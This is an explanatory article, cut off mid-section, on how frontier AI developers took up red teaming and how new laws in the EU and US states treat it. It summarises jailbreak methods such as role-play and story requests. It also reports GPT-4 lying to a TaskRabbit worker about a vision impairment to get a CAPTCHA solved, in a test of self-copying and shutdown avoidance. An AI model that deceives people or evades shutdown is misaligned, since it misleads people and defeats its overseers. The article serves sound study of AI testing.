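# Voluntary Red Teaming of Frontier AI Models: Why Developers Began It and What Limits It

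## What red teaming is and when the law began to require testing

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, with its owner's consent, so that the owner can fix the weakness. Companies that build large AI models have employees and invited outsiders test their products this way, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions or to break into a computer it should leave alone. The companies began years before any law required it, and people who study the practice disagree about why they did so and whether it is enough. Much of it is still voluntary, though the European Union and three American states have passed laws that cover parts of it.

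The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulated conflicts for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, also set up a red and a blue team to work out which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract, so even then the term could mean organized disagreement as well as playing the enemy. In computer security, a red team plays the enemy by breaking into a company's network at the company's request, usually without warning the defenders, who are still called the blue team. It then reports how it got in. Written rules of engagement put some systems off limits.

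A break-in is less clearly defined for a chatbot than for a server, which an intruder either reaches or doesn't. Anyone can talk to a chatbot, and an attacker's main tool is ordinary language. The failure is often just an answer that the chatbot should have withheld, so someone has to decide beforehand which answers those are.

### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and bug bounty

People use several words for testing AI as if they were interchangeable. Take a chatbot that might help someone make a poison.

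A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. The tester asks it a fixed set of toxicology questions, perhaps with its protections switched off, and scores the answers. A high score means that the model has the knowledge, but not necessarily that a stranger could get the model to reveal it.

Red teamers try to get a model to reveal dangerous information. They might pose as someone planning a poisoning, try another approach when the model refuses, and record what worked. Two competent teams may well find different weaknesses. If a team finds none, the company has learned only that those people failed in the time they had.

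An auditor examines the company. For example, an auditor might check whether the developer ran the poison tests it had promised, wrote down the results and showed them to whoever approved the release. The auditor can check all of this from documents and interviews, without using the chatbot.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay people who find faults in its product. The company publishes the rules, sets a prize for getting forbidden instructions out of its chatbot, and pays only those who succeed. This attracts far more attackers than the company could hire, but the company has little idea how hard the unsuccessful ones tried.

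In practice these overlap, especially evaluation and red teaming, because finding the most a model can do takes a red teamer's skill at probing it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Seven of the twelve policies include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, to avoid underestimating them.

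### What the testers test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because that definition shifts as the field advances, lawmakers wanted a measurable threshold. The California statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same number. Under a fixed threshold, a model remains a frontier model in law long after better ones have overtaken it, and a very capable model trained with less computation might never qualify. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

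Before release, outside testers often get a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes most outside evaluation so far as testing checkpoints through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers. If the developer keeps training the model after the testers finish, the public gets a somewhat different model from the one they tested.

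A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In the poison case, it might be training that makes the chatbot refuse, or a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Developers report how they tested a model, and what they found, in a document called a system card. Much of what outsiders know about red teaming comes from these cards, which the companies write themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes system cards as an emerging practice and the adoption of such documentation as uneven. It adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and a red team would want to start from such a list.

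### Who does the testing

A developer's internal red team consists of its own employees. They see a model before outside testers do, can often examine its internals, and remain available to check whether a fix worked. But they also work for the company whose product they are criticizing.

Paid outside contractors can bring knowledge that the developer's staff lack, but the developer decides what they test. A company worried about poisons, for example, might hire a toxicologist for a few weeks, have her test its chatbot and keep her report.

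Independent evaluators such as METR, also called third-party evaluators, choose their own questions and reach their own conclusions. They still need the developer to give them access to test an unreleased model.

The main government institutes that test models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike private testers, they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. Both have tested models by agreement with the developers.

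"External red team" is a loose term for testers from outside the developer, regardless of who pays or directs them. A company that announces external red teaming may mean someone like the toxicologist or an organization like METR, so readers of a system card need to check which.

### Three senses of "voluntary"

A developer may test unprompted. Nobody outside has asked for the test, and the company can drop it without explaining itself to anyone.

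A developer may also test because it has publicly promised to, as seven companies did at the White House in July 2023. Since September 2023, companies have also published safety frameworks that list the dangers they test for and what they will do at given thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and by December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment, but the promise itself carries no fine. The promises also tend to be loosely worded. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

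A developer may also test because a law is coming. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises AI developers to start looking for qualified auditors now, for an audit duty that begins in 2028. A developer that takes this advice and holds a trial audit in 2027 does so voluntarily, but it probably wouldn't without the statute.

An outsider may not be able to tell which of the three reasons led a company to run a test, and one company may have all three. If a legislature repeals its law, a firm that tests for its own purposes will carry on, while a firm that was only preparing for the law may stop. Legislators in California concluded that the promises had partly worked. They found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough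 to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

### When legal duties arrived

The first American duty was a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply. Developers of the largest models had to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of their red-team tests. The order initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations used in training, the figure the states later adopted. It did not give outside testers a right of access to the models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

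Of the European and American measures described here, only the European Union's AI Act plainly orders a developer to attack its own model. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 55, a company whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model and conduct and document adversarial testing, another term for red teaming. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine these companies from 2 August 2026, and gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

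Article 55 does not specify who must carry out adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses this. Under Appendix 3.5, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory is exempt if, for example, its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is optional. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show it some other way. Adversarial testing is therefore compulsory in Europe for every developer in this class, but only signatories have an explicit duty to use external evaluators.

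California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card. A company can meet the third-party part of this duty by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluators took part. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins call the third-party provision "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

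SB 53 still makes a large developer's published commitments enforceable, because the developer must comply with its own framework or face penalties of up to $1 million. If the framework promises independent poison tests before every release, skipping them breaks the law. A violation would be hard to prove if the framework promised outside tests only "as appropriate", which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

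New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet in force. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting requirements, so disclosure rules could tighten without a new statute.

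Illinois added an annual audit requirement when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the step that goes beyond the California and New York laws. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and the audit are not required until 1 January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. It must also get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.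 The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework. In the poison case, the auditor would check whether the company ran the tests its framework describes. The audit does not require anyone to attack the chatbot again, and a company whose framework describes weak tests could pass.

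The poison itself might fall outside all three state laws, which deal with catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. Help with poisoning a water supply could qualify, but help with poisoning one relative would not. Information that anyone can already find in much the same form elsewhere would not qualify either. Much everyday red teaming concerns these smaller harms, and the statutes leave that testing to the developers.

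Federal law lets developers decide nearly everything about red teaming, including whether to do it, whether to let outsiders take part and how much to publish. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up federal tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House finished the testing framework by early August, but participation is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

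The federal government has been more forceful with the states. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a law firm's note, DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Senate negotiators went further in September 2026, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would also override state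 AI laws, so either bill could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

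## How AI developers took up red teaming

### Tay and Microsoft's AI red team

In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day. Users had deliberately got it to send racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers, according to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Microsoft had tested Tay before the launch. Peter Lee, the vice president who apologized for Tay, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

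Tay was unusually easy to corrupt because it learned from the messages people sent it. Most later chatbots finish their training before the public can use them, so users can't corrupt their data in the same way, but they can still type whatever they like. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that users were unlikely to poison the data of OpenAI's GPT-2, but that malicious prompts were a higher risk.

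In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI Red Team, which it describes as a group of experts from several disciplines who think like attackers. The team's early publications dealt with computer security. In October 2020 it worked with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and others to release a framework of threats to machine-learning systems. The same year it built Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI. The team later began to look for harmful content as well, such as stereotypes or the glorification of violence, and for problems that ordinary users might run into without attacking anything. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by Microsoft staff, reports that by January 2025 the company had red teamed more than 100 products that generate text, images or other content.

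### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then still a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited concern about malicious uses and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI publicly released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion.

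In May OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the company worried the model could be used for fake news, emails that impersonate someone, and automated abuse on social media.

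During those nine months, OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for white supremacists or jihadists. The other two groups, at the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias in the model's writing and ways to detect text it had written.

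OpenAI's staff monitored public forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse but nobody sharing malicious code, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion to the press coverage that followed the February announcement. They acknowledged that they would have had trouble detecting misuse by a government or a sophisticated criminal group. Students at Brown University had also published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Delaying the release gave researchers time to study GPT-2, but it could not have stopped anyone determined to get the technology.

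OpenAI let four outside partners examine GPT-2 before releasing it to the public, and one of their findings influenced the decision to release it. Most of this work wasn't red teaming in the usual sense, because GPT-2 had no safeguards to defeat and only Middlebury's researchers set out to make it do something harmful.

### DeepMind uses one model to attack another

People write test questions slowly, and they overlook things, as Microsoft's staff did with Tay. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind reported an experiment in which a language model wrote the questions instead. They used one copy of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to question a chatbot built on another copy. A third, smaller model judged whether the chatbot's answers were offensive.

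In the simplest version, the researchers asked the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million. The judge flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive. Most of the questions were innocuous, which suggests that ordinary users could have received the same answers by accident.

The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the judge found the chatbot's answer offensive. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training had led the attacker to repeat that question. A high success rate can therefore reflect a single weakness found many times. Weaker rewards produced more varied questions but fewer offensive answers.

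The researchers compared their automated attacks with 2,598 questions from an earlier study in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in the Gopher chatbot's offensive answers, 37 were missing from the earlier study's data, so the automated attacker had found failures that people had not. About 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. A developer that used only one method would have missed some of what the other found.

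Automation also made it cheap to look for other kinds of harm:

- **Copied text.** In 1,709 answers the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In about half of these cases the passage occurred only once in that data, so even a rare document could leak.
- **Contact details.** The attacker asked for a phone number in 100,000 different ways, and 3,206 answers included one. Some were real helplines, given out in the wrong context. Others were real cell phone numbers.
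- **Bias.** The attacker wrote the names of thousands of groups of people and questions about them. The chatbot was more often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, than about several religious minorities. The researchers traced this to the instructions they had given it.
- **Long conversations.** When the attacker kept provoking the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more frequent as the conversation went on.

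Developers could see how to fix some of these failures. For example, one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in the training data, and a developer could delete it before training the next model.

The judge was the method's weak point. If it doesn't detect a type of harm, the developer won't see any examples of that harm, however many the attacker produces. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using automated attacks to supplement human testers.

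### Anthropic pays people to attack its chatbots

Later in 2022 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded the year before, published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study that relied on human testers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They told the recruits to get a chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Most recruits earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

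At each turn, participants saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful.

Anthropic used the choices between replies to train a scoring model that estimates how harmless a reply is. It then used the scoring model to build two of the four kinds of chatbot in the study. Each kind came in three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters), and participants didn't know which they were attacking.

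| Kind of chatbot | What Anthropic did | Harmlessness under attack as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Showed the model one sample conversation | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Showed it 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | Generated 16 replies each time and kept the two that the scoring model rated least harmful | No clear trend |
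| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trained the model to write replies that the scoring model rated highly | Improved |

According to the scoring model's ratings, RLHF was the only method that made larger models harder to attack than smaller ones. This was encouraging because developers were about to build much larger models. But Anthropic had trained the RLHF chatbots to do well on those same ratings, and the participants' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types of chatbot. The study is therefore weaker evidence for RLHF than its main result suggests.

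Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, although RLHF matched it at the largest model size. Ganguli and colleagues thought rejection sampling worked partly by making the chatbot evasive. Few people would want to use a chatbot that avoids every hard question, even though it would be harmless.

The prompted chatbots were no harder to attack than the plain ones. Anthropic had expected otherwise, because prompting had done well in its earlier tests, which used fixed lists of questions. The researchers suggested that those questions might have been less hostile than the ones a person asks when they can adapt to each reply. If so, a developer that relied on fixed questions would have overestimated how safe its chatbot was.

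Deciding what counted as a successful attack was also hard. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks and often disagreed with the attackers and with one another. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to yes or no.

The participants' testing also had gaps. About 50 participants made some 80% of the attacks, and a few kept reusing the same template because Anthropic paid by the task. None tried to get the chatbots to write malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. When a participant asked for instructions to build a bomb, neither the participant nor the researchers could be sure that the answer would have worked. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a type of successful attack that does not appear in the participants' data. As one remedy, Ganguli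 and colleagues proposed bringing in outside organizations with specialist knowledge.

Anthropic released all the attacks for other researchers to use. Its researchers acknowledged that someone could train a more harmful model on the attacks, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

### Outside experts test DALL-E 2

OpenAI was already using specialists. In February 2022, the month of the DeepMind study, it invited 23 outside researchers to attack DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed and at first let only about 400 people use the model, none of them commercially.

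Selected developers and companies were using GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text model, in their products while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Vox in 2021 that this order might have to change. OpenAI had testers examine DALL-E 2 before developers and companies used it in their products.

They couldn't eliminate the model's problems, though. OpenAI published examples of gender and racial bias in the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. It had also tried to remove sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, and found that the model then drew fewer women overall. OpenAI disclosed these faults and still went ahead with the preview.

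OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced on 18 May that up to 1,000 more people would get access each week. Early users had made more than 3 million images by then. The company later changed how the system handled requests that mentioned a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI reported that, in its own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

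### Outside experts test GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. More than 50 took part, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), including specialists in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. They worked in rounds, testing an early version and then testing again after OpenAI added protections.

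In one example, an expert asked for help making a dangerous chemical at home from kitchen supplies, and an early version of GPT-4 gave it. OpenAI collected more training data on refusing such requests, and the released version refused. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety work, so it doesn't measure how much the experts contributed. OpenAI also acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

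OpenAI reported that most of the experts had advanced education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its way of finding them probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The company called the exercise useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. It tested whether GPT-4 could keep running without human help by making money, copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. The testers connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and pass tasks to copies of itself.

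GPT-4 could not do this, but one part of the trial became famous. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A human tester had operated the website for the model, so the episode is better evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly than that it could act alone.

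The trial had two important limits. The testers could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on a particular task, which might have brought out abilities they didn't see. They also tested only earlier versions of the model, not the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, which might have helped it with the tasks the earlier versions failed.

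Microsoft also tested GPT-4, because it was building a search chatbot, Bing Chat, on the model. Microsoft said a team of dozens spent hundreds of hours looking for problems before the launch in February 2023. Within days, users were posting long conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns. A year earlier, DeepMind's researchers had also seen their chatbot's replies get worse as conversations went on.

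*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six cases, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and DeepMind's Gopher, and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises at the White House. The first was to carry out both internal and external red teaming.

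The text named five subjects that deserved particular attention:

- whether a model makes it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it helps people find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society.

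Seven companies had agreed to look into whether AI models could copy themselves. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published the result of the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 could do so.

The companies promised to test every major public release of a new model covered by the agreement, and to draw on independent experts. But the agreement covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and without breaking the agreement. The agreement also didn't specify how many experts a company should use, how much time and access they should get, or whether they could publish what they found.

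The companies also agreed to publish reports on their new models that would include the results of adversarial testing, though they could withhold details that would be irresponsible to disclose. They promised to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties or contests.

The promises were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed up in September 2023. The agreement created no body to check on the companies.

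### The public exercise at DEF CON 31

In August 2023, three weeks after the White House announcement, thousands of people could attack AI models in a public red-teaming contest at the 31st DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas. A group called AI Village and two partner organizations ran the contest with White House support. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models.

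Each participant got 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose from 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a false claim about a politician or get a sum wrong. The organizers hid which company had made each model. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations, and roughly 15% of these ended in a successful attack.

The organizers published their findings in 2024. The most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from normal use, since people often succeeded by asking for a story or giving the model a role to play. If developers made a filter strict enough to block such requests, it would also block novelists' requests. People could also get a false or biased answer unintentionally, by asking a question that contained a mistaken assumption, which the model might accept. The models did not generally escalate when users were aggressive,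 and the organizers contrasted this with the way social media systems can push people toward more extreme material.

The 15% figure is weak evidence of how safe any particular model was, because participants chose their own challenges, some much easier than others, and few had time to develop a difficult attack. The exercise was more useful for showing the different ways members of the public, many of them new to red teaming, could make a chatbot fail.

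### Testing agreements with governments

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It also launched the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. At the summit, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the most advanced models before and after release. Their agreement was not legally binding.

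The AI Security Institute spent its first year mainly on models that seemed likely to match or surpass the best available. It looked at whether they could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether they could act without supervision, how they might affect people and society, and how well their safeguards held up. In May 2024 it reported that every model whose safeguards it had attacked was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. By late 2024 it had also run several pre-release tests, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

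Its staff saw their tests as a snapshot of what a model could do and where it was weak. They did not think they could certify a model as safe, because the science was too young.

The United States had set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, according to MeriTalk, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. In most cases, the American team got past Claude's built-in safeguards with jailbreaks that were already publicly available. The institutes published this finding after Anthropic had released the model.

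The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and made it AI companies' main point of contact with the federal government. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had by then been renegotiated to match the new administration's priorities.

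By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure, for example, what information about weapons a model can provide without first having to get around its refusals. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

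The voluntary hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026 are narrower, and are meant to happen before a model's wide release. The White House completed the framework for them weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, and an official told reporters that talks on the next steps were under way, as Stanciuc reported. The government offers to do this testing itself, whereas President Biden's order, since revoked, had relied on the developers' own red teaming.

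## How a red-teaming exercise is run

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., November 2024) divides an exercise with outside testers into four steps. The developer picks testers to suit the harms it is worried about, decides which version of the model they get, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their results into tests it can repeat. Then it has to fix the model, test it again and report what happened.

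### Choosing the harms and the testers

A developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might use the AI to harm whom, and how. A novice who wants to poison a relative needs different help from a chemist who wants to poison a reservoir, so testers looking for one kind of help might miss the other. The developer's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen early results and know where the AI has improved. Outside experts then add to these priorities or narrow them.

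OpenAI tests its safeguards against biological attacks using three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company thinks these attackers would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries more about persistent probing than about a single answer getting past one safeguard. If that assumption is wrong, tests built on it will understate the danger. OpenAI has shown the scenarios to a few trusted outsiders but has not published them because they could help an attacker.

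Developers choose testers according to the harms they want to examine. OpenAI concentrated on science, hacking and autonomy when it tested GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias in pictures when it tested DALL-E 3, an image generator. Anthropic has worked with Thorn on child safety and with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, according to its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024). The company acknowledged that most of its red teaming was in English and from an American perspective. One exception was a project with a Singaporean government agency, in which testing covered Tamil, Mandarin and Malay as well as English.

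Red teaming can harm the testers, who have to read abuse for hours or think like someone planning a poisoning. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. They also note that experts who see a model early may get a head start on rival researchers and businesses.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Next the developer decides which version of the model to give the testers. A version that refuses nothing, called a helpful-only model, shows what information the AI can provide. If a toxicologist asks it for a poison and gets a recipe that wouldn't work, the model may be unable to produce a working one. A version with safeguards might refuse to answer her, which would show that the safeguards held against her, but not how much a more skilled attacker could get out of the model.

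Developers may have to build a helpful-only model separately, because they often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. An early checkpoint is a poor substitute. It can be hard to use and less capable than the finished model, so testers may underestimate how dangerous the finished model is.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what a developer should conclude from each combination of results:

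| Before safeguards | After safeguards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to release, even if anyone can download it |
| No dangerous ability found | Model complies | Possibly safe to release, but a more capable model would need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Model refuses | Possibly safe to offer through an API, if nobody can steal the model or retrain it to comply |
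| Dangerous ability found | Model complies | Unsafe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

If a company reports only refusals, readers can't tell the first row from the third, where someone who stole the model could strip out its safeguards and have a dangerous tool. If it reports only abilities, they can't distinguish the third and fourth rows, even though the safeguards determine whether releasing those models is safe.

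The same researchers, from the research organization FAR.AI, tried this on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). They had no helpful-only versions, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough for ordinary models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three with fewer than 15%.

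o1 looked as risky as GPT-4o on knowledge alone and about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro on refusals alone, although it would have been more useful than Gemini to anyone who got past its refusals. Making a weapon takes much more than answering chemistry questions, so the exercise is better as an illustration than as a rating of the four models.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that few covered tests both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 included only tests with safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities, but had not defined "low-refusal" or reported the matching tests with safeguards. OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for o1.

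OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. The card also includes an example of refusals hiding ability. On questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for the questions the model refused.

Developers typically measure a model's dangerous abilities first, then add and test safeguards only if the model crosses a threshold, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Bowen and colleagues propose testing safeguards even on a harmless model, to learn whether they would work on a more dangerous one.

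### Running the test

Testers can send thousands of requests automatically through an API, or use the ordinary chat window to see what a customer would see. OpenAI has also given testers a platform that shows several answers to the same question side by side.

An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed actions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a poor harness can make a capable model look weak. A low limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, can have the same effect. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens in a hacking test instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the institute had not found the best the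 models could do.

The right setup depends on what the tester wants to claim:

- **The most a model can do.** The tester should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have.
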